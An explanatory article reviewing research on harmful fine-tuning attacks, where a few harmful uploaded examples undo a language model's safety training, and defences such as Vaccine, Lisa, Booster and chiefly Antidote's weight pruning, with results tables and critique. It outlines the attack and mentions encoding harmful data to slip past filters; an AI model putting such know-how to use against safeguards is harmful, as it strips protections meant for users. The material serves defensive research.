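# Antidote: restoring a language model's safety after harmful fine-tuning by pruning weights

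## Harmful fine-tuning and the defences Vaccine, Lisa and Booster

Antidote is a method for repairing a large language model that has lost its safety training. Companies that sell access to language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and some also let customers train the models further on their own data. This further training, called fine-tuning, can undo the refusals. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) proposed waiting until the customer's fine-tuning is finished, then setting to zero the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) that matter most for harmful answers. Two of the five authors, Tiansheng Huang and Ling Liu, were at Georgia Tech, and the other three were at Dolby Laboratories. The Georgia Tech group had already posted two defences, Vaccine and Lisa, and a third, Booster, followed within weeks. AntiDote, a tamper-resistance method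 that other authors presented at AAAI 2026, is unrelated.

### What a few harmful examples do

In fine-tuning-as-a-service, a customer uploads example questions and answers, and the provider trains its model on them and hosts the customised result. OpenAI sells this service. The customer controls only the data, and the provider picks the training algorithm and all its settings. The group's survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), describes two ways harmful data gets in. Most often the customer has collected it by accident and never checked. A malicious customer might also upload it on purpose, draw harmful answers from the provider's own servers, and leave the provider legally liable.

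A small amount of harmful data is enough to weaken a model's safety training. In *Booster* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues applied their own safety training to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a simple task, labelling sentences as positive or negative. When all the examples were clean, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of harmful requests. This rose to 21.9% when fifty of the 1,000 examples were harmful, and to 61.7% when two hundred were. Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that ordinary, benign datasets also weaken safety training, though less.

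The survey measures the damage with two losses. A loss is the quantity that training reduces, and a low loss on a set of examples means the model is likely to give the answers in that set. As the share of harmful data rises, the loss on the original safety examples increases, so the model becomes less likely to give the safe answers. The loss on harmful examples falls, even on those the customer never uploaded, which is why fifty bad answers can make the model less safe on thousands of other requests. Accuracy on the customer's own task hardly changes, so a provider who checks only that accuracy would not notice the damage.

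The group's defences all assume that a fraction p of the customer's data, called the harmful ratio, consists of harmful requests with harmful answers, and that the provider cannot cleanly separate these from the rest. They also assume that the provider has an alignment dataset, in which harmful requests come with safe answers, and a second dataset, in which harmful requests come with harmful answers. Vaccine and Lisa use only the alignment dataset. Booster and Antidote need both, and Antidote calls the harmful one the realignment dataset. The provider's harmful examples must differ from the attacker's, because a defence that already had the attack data would not be meaningfully tested. The experiments draw both sets of harmful examples from the same collection, which may make the defence easier than it would be against a real attack.

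### BeaverTails and the two metrics

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built that collection, *BeaverTails*, at Peking University. They took provocative questions from earlier red-teaming work (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer them, and paid crowdworkers to judge each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. A pair counts as safe only if it carries no risk in any category. The larger release has 333,963 judgements on 99,734 distinct pairs, and 55% of the judgements are "unsafe". The crowdworkers agreed on the safe/unsafe label about 82% of the time.

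Ji and colleagues also trained a moderation model on these labels, which experimenters use to compute the main metric, the harmful score. They give the fine-tuned model harmful requests that it did not see in training, then pass each request and answer to the moderation model. The harmful score is the percentage of answers flagged as unsafe, so lower is better. Fine-tuning accuracy measures performance on the customer's task, and higher is better. To represent that task, experiments usually use SST2 (sentiment), AGNEWS (sorting news by topic), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions, with GPT-4 rating the answers). Both metrics are needed because a model that answered everything with gibberish would have an excellent harmful score but poor fine-tuning accuracy.

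Harmful scores can be meaningfully compared only within a single paper. After fine-tuning on entirely clean data, the undefended model scored 48.6 in the Vaccine experiments, 34.6 in Lisa's and 1.3 in Booster's. The most likely reason for the difference is the alignment data. For Vaccine and Lisa, the group used answers that BeaverTails labels as safe, which are not necessarily refusals. For Booster, they switched to a version that other researchers had enriched with refusals. The Antidote manuscript uses the original BeaverTails labels, and its undefended model scores 52.3 even when the customer's data is clean. In several of these papers, the model was therefore far from safe before any attack.

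### Before, during or after

A defence can act at three points: it can harden the model during the original safety training, change how the customer's fine-tuning runs, or repair the fine-tuned model. Later versions of the survey add a fourth, pre-training, where developers filter harmful text out of the raw training corpus. A provider can harden a model once and reuse it for every customer, whereas defences applied during or after fine-tuning add work to every fine-tuning job.

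The obvious first defence is to filter the uploaded data. The group tested the BeaverTails moderation model as a filter and found that it let through 7.71% of harmful examples and removed 3.64% of harmless ones. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied such a filter before ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over harmful ratios from 10% to 100%, the harmful score fell from 45.9 to 39.1, a useful reduction but far from a solution. OpenAI and Google have since adopted filters of this kind. Attackers responded by encoding harmful examples so that a filter does not recognise them, or by choosing benign examples that do unusual damage.

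According to the survey, Vaccine was first posted on 2 February 2024, Lisa on 28 May, Antidote on 18 August and Booster on 3 September. The 2024 Antidote manuscript compares the method with Vaccine and Lisa but not with Booster, which was posted about two weeks after Antidote. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) cites Lisa from the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings. The group's code page, git-disl, lists Booster as an oral presentation at ICLR 2025 and Antidote as an ICML 2025 paper, though it labels its Antidote code an "unofficial re-implementation".

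### From Vaccine to Booster

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) began with a measurement of how fine-tuning changes a model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next. Huang, Hu and Liu recorded the embeddings of the alignment dataset before and after fine-tuning and found that they moved further when the customer's data contained more harmful examples. They called this harmful embedding drift and conjectured that it breaks the model's refusals because the shifted embeddings no longer encode the request properly. The evidence is a correlation between drift and harmful score. In the survey, the group leave open whether every attack of this kind produces drift.

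If drift is the problem, a model that gives safe answers despite drift should survive fine-tuning. Vaccine's objective during safety training is

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of f(w, ε)

where w stands for the weights, ε for a shift added to the embeddings at every layer, and f for the loss on the alignment dataset with that shift in place. The inner maximum picks the most damaging shift of total size ρ or less. The outer minimum looks for weights that keep the safe answers likely anyway. Each training step needs two passes through the model. The first computes the direction in which a change to the embeddings would raise the loss fastest, and the algorithm sets ε to a step of length ρ that way. The second pass computes the loss with ε added and updates the weights.

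The direction of the shift matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the calculated shift with random noise, one setting gave a harmful score of 56.0 with 73.8% accuracy, while a calculated shift gave 49.0 with 93.6%. Very heavy noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy on the two-way sentiment task fell to 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

In the main experiment, averaged over five harmful ratios, Vaccine scored 46.4 against 53.2 for the undefended baseline, and accuracy fell by one point. Its advantage shrank from 9.8 points when 5% of the data was harmful to 3.4 points at 20%. Vaccine made each step of safety training take about twice as long. Huang and colleagues measured only about 0.1 GB of extra memory, but Liu and colleagues, in *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), call the memory overhead significant and shift only selected layers to reduce it.

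Lisa was a response to the group's finding that a long enough fine-tuning run still breaks the alignment Vaccine is meant to protect. It intervenes at the second point, during the customer's fine-tuning. The provider alternates between steps on the alignment dataset and steps on the customer's data, so that the model continues to train on safe answers while it learns the task. This worked modestly when the two datasets got equal time. But a provider wants to use most of the computation on the customer's task, and with 100 alignment steps to every 900 customer steps, the harmful score was 48.4, against 51.6 with no alignment steps at all. Huang and colleagues found that with this uneven split, the weights changed a lot in each phase and the training did not converge.

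Their remedy was a proximal term, a penalty on distance. In the alignment phase the model minimises

f(w) + (μ/2)‖w − v‖²

where f is the loss on the alignment dataset, v is the set of weights at the end of the previous customer phase, and μ sets how hard the penalty pulls. The customer phase has the same form, with the customer's loss in place of f and the end of the latest alignment phase as the anchor. The authors prove that the procedure converges if μ is large enough relative to the smoothness of the losses.

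On sentiment data with 5,000 examples, again averaged over five harmful ratios, Lisa's harmful score was 39.6, compared with 48.3 for the undefended baseline, and its accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 95.3%. In the ablation, alternation without the penalty lowered the harmful score only to 46.1. The penalty without any alignment data lowered it to 32.5, below the full method's score, but accuracy fell to 87.0%. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from staying close to the aligned weights, while the alignment data mainly lets the model learn the customer's task without losing all of that gain. Lisa adds about 8% to training time and 3 GB of memory, and the provider incurs this overhead for each customer.

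That recurring cost sent the group back to the first point with Booster, this time with the harmful dataset in hand. Huang and colleagues observed that every training step on harmful data lowers the loss on harmful data generally, while steps on sentiment data do not. They therefore trained the model so that a harmful step would achieve less:

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − s·∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

Here f is again the loss on the alignment dataset and h is the loss on the harmful one. The expression w − s·∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖ gives the weights after one simulated step, of length s, in the direction that makes harmful answers more likely. The bracket is therefore the drop in harmful loss that one step of an attack would cause, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. An exact solution would require second derivatives, which take a great deal of compute for a model of this size, so Booster treats the part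 that involves them as constant and computes three ordinary gradients per step. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, but the customer's fine-tuning took no longer than before.

A Booster model starts with a lower loss on harmful data than the undefended model, but it is protected because that loss falls slowly once the attack begins. Averaged over harmful ratios from zero to 20%, Booster's harmful score was 10.9, compared with 21.9 for Lisa, 28.2 for Vaccine and 33.6 with no defence. Its accuracy was 2.6 points above the undefended baseline, which the authors attribute to less overfitting on refusals.

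However, Booster is sensitive to how it is set up. Raising λ from its default of 5 to 100 increased the harmful score to 77.2. With fifty harmful examples in the provider's dataset the score was 5.1, but with twenty it was 54.0. Booster was also less effective against larger attacks. When a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, going from 1,000 examples to 2,500 raised the score from 8.3 to 50.9.

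### A later comparison

Each of these results comes from the method's inventors. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), a team centred on Monash University, were promoting their own defence in *Antibody* but had no stake in how the other three ranked. During safety training, Antibody looks for weights around which the loss on harmful data is nearly flat, so that harmful examples produce only small updates. Booster's update rule is the special case with a constant penalty strength. During fine-tuning, Antibody reduces the influence of any example for which the model assigns a higher probability to a stock refusal than to the customer's answer. The table gives harmful scores for Llama 2 7B when a fifth of the customer's data is harmful, with average accuracy in the last column.

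| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 39.5 | 33.6 | 62.6 |
| Vaccine | 44.2 | 39.7 | 23.6 | 55.9 | 40.9 | 60.0 |
| Lisa | 22.9 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 61.0 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 36.9 | 19.0 | 65.2 |
| Antibody | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 | 7.0 | 63.5 |

Vaccine did worse than no defence on three of the four tasks. In the Booster paper, it had already done worse than the undefended baseline on AlpacaEval, though it did better on the other three tasks. Vaccine's gains in its original setting do not carry over reliably to other settings.

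Lisa and Booster both remained effective. Lisa has the better overall average, but its lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval, where Nguyen and colleagues ran each method once rather than three times. Booster did better over the other three tasks, averaging about 13 to Lisa's 17, so the choice between them is closer than it looks from the overall averages. On the mathematics task, Booster was safer than Lisa when 5% or 10% of the data was harmful, and Lisa was safer from 15% upwards. Lisa also solved only 9.2% of the mathematics problems, against 10.9% for the undefended model and 16.3% for Booster. A provider expecting light contamination would probably pick Booster, while one expecting heavy contamination would have reason to prefer Lisa.

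### Repair after the fact

With Antidote, the group moved to the third point, after fine-tuning. The survey lists several earlier repair methods, including Safe LoRA (May 2024), which projects the changes made in fine-tuning onto directions associated with safety. Providers could in principle repeat the whole safety training after each customer's order, but according to the survey they avoid this because it costs too much and may damage what the model has just learned for the customer.

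In the Antidote manuscript, Huang and colleagues added an argument for repairing the model after fine-tuning. Vaccine and Lisa both have to withstand the customer's fine-tuning, and in the group's tests they failed when the learning rate was high or the run was long. A repair that starts from the finished model appears not to depend on how the damage came about. The abstract of the published version, *Antidote*, also argues that removing the harmful parameters should restore the model "regardless of how those harmful parameters are formed in the fine-tuning stage". About two weeks after Antidote, the group also posted Booster, which hardens the model before fine-tuning. In January 2025, Huang co-authored Panacea, another post-fine-tuning defence.

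## How Antidote finds and removes weights

Antidote adds one step to the end of the provider's usual pipeline, which is otherwise unchanged. In this step, the provider scores every weight using only the finished weights and a set of harmful examples, then sets the highest-scoring fraction to zero.

### The three stages

In the default experiment in the 2024 manuscript, Huang and colleagues first train Llama 2 7B for safety on 5,000 alignment examples for 20 epochs (passes through the data). They then fine-tune it for another 20 epochs on 5,000 customer examples, a fifth of them harmful. Both stages use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a pair of much smaller matrices, called an adaptor, whose product is added to the original weights. Each stage trains its own adaptor. Neither stage includes a special defence, so at this point the model is identical to the undefended baseline.

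The third stage uses the realignment dataset, here 2,000 examples. The provider runs them through the fine-tuned model and records the activations, the numbers that arrive at each weight as the model processes text. Each weight then gets a Wanda score:

h(w, D)ⱼ = (1/|D|) Σ |wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂, summed over every example X in D

Here w is the list of all the weights, wⱼ is the j-th weight, and |wⱼ| is its size regardless of sign. D is the dataset and |D| is the number of examples in it. Xⱼ is the list of activations that weight j multiplies while the model processes example X, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The symbol ‖·‖₂ means the square root of the sum of the squares of these activations, which measures their overall size. Since |wⱼ| is the same for every example, the score is the weight's size times the average size of its input.

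The next formula picks the weights to remove:

m = ArgTopK_α( h(ŵ, D_realign) )

The hat on ŵ marks the weights as they stand after the customer's fine-tuning, and D_realign is the realignment dataset. ArgTopK_α finds the fraction α of weights with the highest scores. The result, m, is a mask: a list as long as the list of weights, with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for each of the others. The last formula applies it:

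w̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ ŵ

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Weights where the mask has a 1 become zero, and the rest keep their values. The provider deploys the result, w̃, without further training.

In their lay summary for ICML, Huang and colleagues describe Antidote as finding "a few harmful parameters" and zeroing them out, but a tenth of a seven-billion-weight model is about 700 million weights.

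### A compression score used in reverse

The score comes from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to make models smaller by deleting weights without retraining. The traditional approach deletes the smallest weights, but this works badly on large language models because a few of their internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. A tiny weight attached to one of these features can affect the output more than a large weight attached to an ordinary one. The score corrects for this by multiplying weight size by input size. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Llama 2 7B's weights reduced its average accuracy on seven tasks from 59.7% to 56.2%, while deleting the smallest half reduced it to 51.1%.

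Antidote deletes the highest-scoring weights, whereas Wanda deletes the lowest. A low score is a good reason to expect that deleting a weight will do little harm, because the weight hardly affects the output. A high score on harmful text means that deleting the weight will change the output a lot, but it doesn't show whether the model will start refusing or just get worse at producing text. Each realignment example contains both the harmful request and the answer, so weights that help the model recognise a dangerous request, which it needs to do in order to refuse, could score highly too.

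The very large features are a particular worry because zeroing them badly damages a model's ability to predict text, according to earlier work cited by Sun and colleagues. These features are large on the general web text that Wanda uses for scoring, so the weights attached to them probably score highly on harmful text too, and Antidote's mask should catch many of them. It is therefore surprising that Antidote loses so little accuracy in its own experiments. One reason may be that the main test, sentiment labelling, is easy. Another may be that the mask zeroes entries only in the LoRA adaptors, which would probably do much less damage than zeroing a tenth of the full model. Huang and colleagues do not explain how the mask treats the adaptors.

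The harmful examples have limited influence on which weights Antidote removes, because all the weights that multiply the same input share the same activation size. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the realignment dataset supplies 4,096 numbers to help rank almost 17 million weights. The rest of the ranking depends on the sizes of the weights, which don't change with the text the provider uses for scoring.

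The manuscript does not state whether Antidote ranks weights across the whole model, within each layer or within each output. Its formula for the mask runs over a single list of weights, which, read literally, means one ranking for the entire model. Sun and colleagues instead compare each weight only with the others that feed the same output, so they remove the same share of inputs from every output. They found this consistently better for language models than ranking across a whole layer, but saw no such advantage in image classifiers. With a global ranking, Antidote could remove far more than the fraction α of the weights in layers with large activations and almost none in others. Anyone reproducing the method would have to settle this first, since the same α could produce quite different models.

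The two procedures also prune in a different order. Sun and colleagues prune one layer, then recompute the activations that reach the next layer before scoring its weights. As written, Antidote scores every weight on the unpruned model and applies the whole mask at once, so its scores don't reflect how removing weights in early layers changes the inputs to later layers.

### A worked example

Suppose four weights feed a single output, with the invented values below. The third column gives activation sizes from harmful text, and the fifth gives activation sizes from benign text.

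| Weight | Value | Activation size (harmful) | Score (harmful) | Activation size (benign) | Score (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| B | −2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With α = 0.25, Antidote removes one weight in four. A has the highest score on harmful text, so the mask is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the weights become (0, −2.0, 0.1, 1.0). Wanda, used for compression at the same ratio, would delete D because its input is so small, even though D is the second-largest weight.

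A also has the highest score on benign text. It matters to this output on both kinds of text, so deleting it would disrupt both. If any of the four weights should be called harmful, it is C, whose score is nine times higher on harmful text than on benign text. But C ranks only third on harmful text, so Antidote would not remove it unless α were at least 0.75, which would remove A and B as well.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), which Huang and colleagues cite, studies which parts of a model are responsible for its safe behaviour. One of its methods uses a stricter rule than Antidote's. It selects the weights that score highest on safety data, then excludes any that also rank near the top on utility data, which represents the model's ordinary work. In the example, the same approach would select only C, because the top three weights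 on harmful text are A, B and C, and the top two on benign text are A and B. Antidote has no such exclusion step. The step adds a second cut-off to tune, and the study searched values from 0.1% to 90% for both.

### How many weights to remove

The mask ratio α sets the fraction of weights that Antidote removes. The paper reports these results for the sentiment task, and the top row shows the undefended baseline under the default settings.

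| Mask ratio α | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 79.4 | 95.18 |
| 0.01 | 73.6 | 94.95 |
| 0.05 | 68.7 | 94.50 |
| 0.10 | 64.6 | 93.35 |
| 0.15 | 58.9 | 91.06 |
| 0.25 | 57.0 | 80.05 |

Removing the first few weights lowers the harmful score with the least loss of accuracy. Pruning 1% of the weights lowers the harmful score by almost six points and accuracy by about a quarter of a point. Going from 10% to 15% lowers the harmful score by a similar amount, but accuracy falls by 2.3 points. Going from 15% to 25% lowers the harmful score by only 1.9 points, while accuracy falls by 11 points on a task where guessing would get half the answers right.

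No setting in the table makes the model safe. Even with a quarter of the weights removed, the moderation model flags 57% of answers, compared with 52.3% for an undefended model trained on entirely clean customer data. In these experiments, Antidote reverses much of the additional damage from the harmful examples but does not make up for the model's weak original safety training.

The manuscript is inconsistent about which α the main experiments used. The setup gives a default of 0.2, but the main results under default settings, a harmful score of 64.6 and an accuracy of 93.35, exactly match those for α = 0.1. A run at 0.2 is unlikely to have a harmful score of 64.6, since the score has already fallen to 58.9 at 0.15. The main sentiment experiments therefore almost certainly removed 10% of the weights.

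For GSM8K, the school mathematics task, the setup specifies a lower ratio of 0.05, although Huang and colleagues write elsewhere that they did not tune α for each dataset. Even at that ratio, the share of problems solved fell from 21.9% to 16.1%. Pruning seems to reduce accuracy much more in mathematics than in sentiment labelling. So although the provider can ignore how the fine-tuning was run, it would probably need to check accuracy on each customer's task before settling on a ratio.

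### What the repair costs

Scoring only runs the model on text, without the gradient calculations that make training compute-intensive. On one high-end Nvidia H100 chip, ordinary safety training took 0.92 hours and the customer's fine-tuning took 0.78. Antidote added 0.04 hours, or about two and a half minutes. The paper lists a total of 1.78 hours, but the three stages add up to 1.74, which also fits the stated 2% increase over the pipeline without Antidote. Scoring used 22.4 GB of memory, less than the 35.5 GB used for safety training, so it did not raise peak memory use.

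Vaccine took 2.63 hours in total, about 1.5 times as long as the undefended pipeline. Its extra 0.92 hours are spent only once, whereas Antidote adds 0.04 hours to every fine-tuning job, so the total extra time would be equal after 23 jobs. This is a minor drawback for Antidote, because it lengthens each job by only about 5%.

Lisa added even less time, about 0.02 hours per customer, but it needed 53 GB of memory during fine-tuning, compared with 33 GB for the undefended method. Vaccine used about 21 GB more than ordinary safety training. Both increases are far larger than the group reported in the Lisa and Vaccine papers, so memory comparisons between these methods depend heavily on the set-up.

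Huang and colleagues suggest that the zeros might also make the repaired model faster to run, but they leave this for future work. A speedup is doubtful at the ratios they use. Sun and colleagues explain that Nvidia's hardware can speed up models whose zeros follow a regular pattern, such as two in every four neighbouring weights. Removing a tenth of the weights, wherever they fall, does not produce that pattern.

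### Other repairs after fine-tuning

Antidote's formulas don't use the model from before fine-tuning on the customer's data, even though the provider has a copy. Antidote can therefore delete a weight that fine-tuning barely changed, along with whatever that weight contributed to the original model. Several other repair methods use an earlier or safer version of the model to decide what to correct.

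*Safe LoRA* (2024) compares the direction of the update that fine-tuning adds to each layer with an alignment matrix. If the two differ too much, it projects the update, keeping only the part that lies along the safety-related directions. The method needs no example data or training, but in the *SafeMERGE* (2025) experiments it needed two versions of the same model, one from before and one from after its developer's instruction and safety training, to compute the projection for each layer. The researchers also had to tune the threshold that determines when an update is projected.

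*NLSR* (2024) replaces damaged parts instead of deleting them. The provider first creates a reference model by strengthening the aligned model's safety, then scores its neurons to find the ones critical to safety. In layers where the customer's model differs too much from the reference, the method copies in the reference's safety-critical neurons, again without training.

IRR, short for "identify, remove and recalibrate", is the closest of these to Antidote because it also removes parameters it classifies as unsafe. However, it removes only the change that fine-tuning made to a weight, which returns the weight to its earlier value instead of setting it to zero. It then adjusts the changes it keeps.

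In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the damaged model again, for ten epochs on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. They chose this example from 256 candidates with an optimisation procedure and used it in all their safety experiments. According to them, so little data is enough because the training signal from safety examples lies in a few directions, which point almost exactly opposite to the signal from harmful examples.

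Zhang and colleagues also ran Antidote on a Llama 2 7B chat model they had fine-tuned to write database queries. They measured how often the model complied with malicious requests, how closely its queries matched the correct ones, and how much time each repair added.

| Method | Harmful compliance (%) | Query score | Extra time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 15.4 | 99.4 | – |
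| Vaccine | 14.6 | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0 | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Antidote | 10.8 | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| One safety example | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.02 |

Antidote was safer than Vaccine or Lisa in this test, but it removed less than a third of the harmful compliance and lost more task performance than either. Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own method, retraining on one example, and the customer data was benign, so the damage to repair was mild. They also tested their method, but not Antidote, on heavier damage. After they mixed 100 harmful examples into the query data, Llama 3 8B complied with 96.7% of malicious requests, and retraining on one example reduced this to zero. The same method reduced Mistral 7B's compliance from 98.2% to 17.0%, below the 23.6% it started with. The survey's objections to repeating the safety training for each customer were cost and lost task performance. Neither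 applies to retraining on one example, which took half as long as Antidote's pruning and left the query score unchanged.

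## Does the repair work whatever the fine-tuning settings?

Huang and colleagues call Antidote "agnostic" to the fine-tuning settings. A provider can run the repair without knowing the settings, because the formulas use only the finished weights and the realignment dataset. Other methods that start from the finished model share this advantage. The word "agnostic" also suggests that the repair works about equally well after any kind of fine-tuning, which only experiments can establish. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Safe LoRA and other repairs from the same months may be just as insensitive to the settings, but they compared Antidote only with defences that act earlier.

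### The argument against earlier defences

The two settings that matter most are the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of epochs, which controls how many steps there are. Huang and colleagues report that four earlier defences get worse as either setting increases, a weakness they call hyper-parameter sensitivity.

The four are Vaccine, Lisa, RepNoise and LDIFS. RepNoise (Domenic Rosati and colleagues, 2024) acts during safety training, pushing the model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise so that later fine-tuning has little harmful knowledge to recover. LDIFS (Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues, 2023) acts during the customer's fine-tuning, adding a penalty that keeps the hidden embeddings of the customer's data close to those the aligned model produces.

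Vaccine and RepNoise make the model more resistant before the attack, but larger or more numerous training steps can weaken that resistance. Lisa and LDIFS try to keep the model near its aligned state, but large steps can move it too far away. A provider could avoid both problems by using a lower learning rate and fewer epochs, but Huang and colleagues argue that customers need a high enough learning rate and enough epochs to get good accuracy.

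### Learning rate

The Antidote paper tests this by varying the learning rate by a factor of 10,000. It keeps its default set-up for Llama 2 7B (5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, and 20 epochs), except that the task is GSM8K, which tests mathematics. Each cell in the table gives the harmful score, then the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | Average |
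|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 52.8 / 4.3 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 79.8 / 23.3 | 72.2 / 17.3 |
| RepNoise | 52.5 / 4.8 | 70.1 / 12.6 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 75.5 / 24.7 | 71.5 / 18.1 |
| Vaccine | 46.5 / 1.8 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 77.5 / 25.8 | 70.0 / 17.6 |
| Lisa | 52.3 / 4.0 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 77.3 / 24.7 | 64.4 / 14.0 |
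| LDIFS | 53.2 / 4.0 | 56.1 / 4.8 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 78.5 / 14.1 | 63.1 / 6.9 |
| Antidote | 53.5 / 4.1 | 61.8 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 17.5 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 | 63.0 / 13.9 |

On average, Antidote lowers the harmful score by 9.16 points and accuracy by 3.46. The manuscript's text gives 6.56 and 0.38, so it understates both the reduction in harm and the loss of accuracy. It also says that Lisa and LDIFS reduce harm more, but Antidote has the lowest average harmful score in the table. The text and tables disagree in several other places. The tables are more reliable, since their averages match their entries.

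Antidote's harmful score varies with the learning rate, rising from 53.5 to 68.8, though the undefended baseline rises much further. At the lowest rate the model had barely learned anything, so there was little damage to repair. At the three rates from 10⁻⁵ upwards, Antidote's score stays between 65.3 and 68.8, but the undefended score is also nearly flat, so these rates test the repair on roughly the same amount of damage. Antidote lowers the score by 14.5, 12.5 and 11.0 points respectively, slightly less as the learning rate rises.

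Lisa and LDIFS fit the sensitivity argument well. As the learning rate rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, Lisa's advantage over the undefended baseline shrinks from 15.7 points to 2.5, and LDIFS's from 21.1 to 1.3. Vaccine helps a little at the two lowest rates and hardly at all above them. RepNoise's gain is largest at the highest rate, at 4.3 points, which is the opposite of what the argument implies.

The claim that customers need high settings is only partly right. The undefended model solves 23.1% of the problems at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and gains almost nothing from higher rates. The model defended with Lisa learns more slowly, solving 13.6% at 10⁻⁵ and matching the undefended model only at 10⁻⁴, where its harmful score is 73.2. Huang and colleagues kept the word "agnostic" in the published abstract but dropped the manuscript's statement that high settings are necessary for performance.

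In this experiment, a model fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and then repaired with Antidote was both safer and more accurate than an undefended model fine-tuned at 10⁻⁶, so lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ was not a good substitute for the repair. But a provider can also change other settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, with no loss of usefulness, by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps well. They were challenging the belief that fine-tuning inevitably harms safety even on harmless data, so their result may not extend to data that is one-fifth harmful.

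### Epochs and the share of harmful data

Training length made little difference to Antidote's harmful score. Over runs of 1 to 40 epochs on the mathematics task, it stayed between 61.5 and 66.8, 12 to 15 points below the undefended baseline. Lisa's score rose from 55.4 to 75.0 and LDIFS's from 56.7 to 72.4. Again, the undefended score changed little, from 76.5 after one epoch to 78.7 after forty, so the longer runs added little damage for Antidote to repair.

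The loss of accuracy varied more. After pruning with Antidote, the model solved 16.2% of the mathematics problems on average, about a third fewer than the undefended baseline's 24.0%. The gap was 5.8 points after 20 epochs and 10.7 after 40. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues mention an accuracy loss of "up to" 1.83 points, which matches the default sentiment experiment but not the mathematics results. The customer also had little to gain from longer fine-tuning, because undefended accuracy was 25.8% after 5 epochs and 24.6% after 40.

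The next experiment varied the harmful ratio, using the sentiment task.

| Method | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 52.3 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 73.5 | 95.0 |
| RepNoise | 42.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 72.3 | 94.8 |
| Vaccine | 44.8 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 73.7 | 94.9 |
| Lisa | 53.0 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 72.1 | 63.8 | 93.1 |
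| LDIFS | 51.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 66.5 | 93.5 |
| Antidote | 52.9 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 60.9 | 93.1 |

With contaminated data, Antidote lowers the harmful score by 15 to 18 points at every ratio of harmful examples. Lisa does equally well at 5% but falls behind as the ratio rises. With clean data, Antidote brings no gain, and accuracy drops from 95.9% to 93.6%. A provider who cannot tell which customers uploaded harmful examples would have to prune every model, so customers with clean data would lose accuracy to a repair they didn't need.

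The amount of fine-tuning data mattered somewhat more. With only 100 examples, 20 of them harmful, Antidote lowered the harmful score from 65.5 to 57.0. Across dataset sizes from 100 to 5,000 examples, it lowered the harmful score by an average of 14.7 points and accuracy by 1.8. Lisa had a lower average harmful score than Antidote (58.3 against 61.4), but with 2,000 examples or fewer it labelled less than half the sentences correctly.

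Some of Antidote's lead may come from how Huang and colleagues set up the other methods. They ran Vaccine and Lisa with default settings and changed RepNoise's because the defaults made training unstable. They describe searching for a better setting only for LDIFS, where they tried five values of its penalty.

### Other tasks, models and combinations

Antidote lowered the average harmful score across the four customer tasks from 77.7 to 65.0, and average accuracy from 63.3 to 59.8. Accuracy fell most on mathematics, followed by news sorting, where it fell 4.7 points. It fell only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, the open-ended instruction task.

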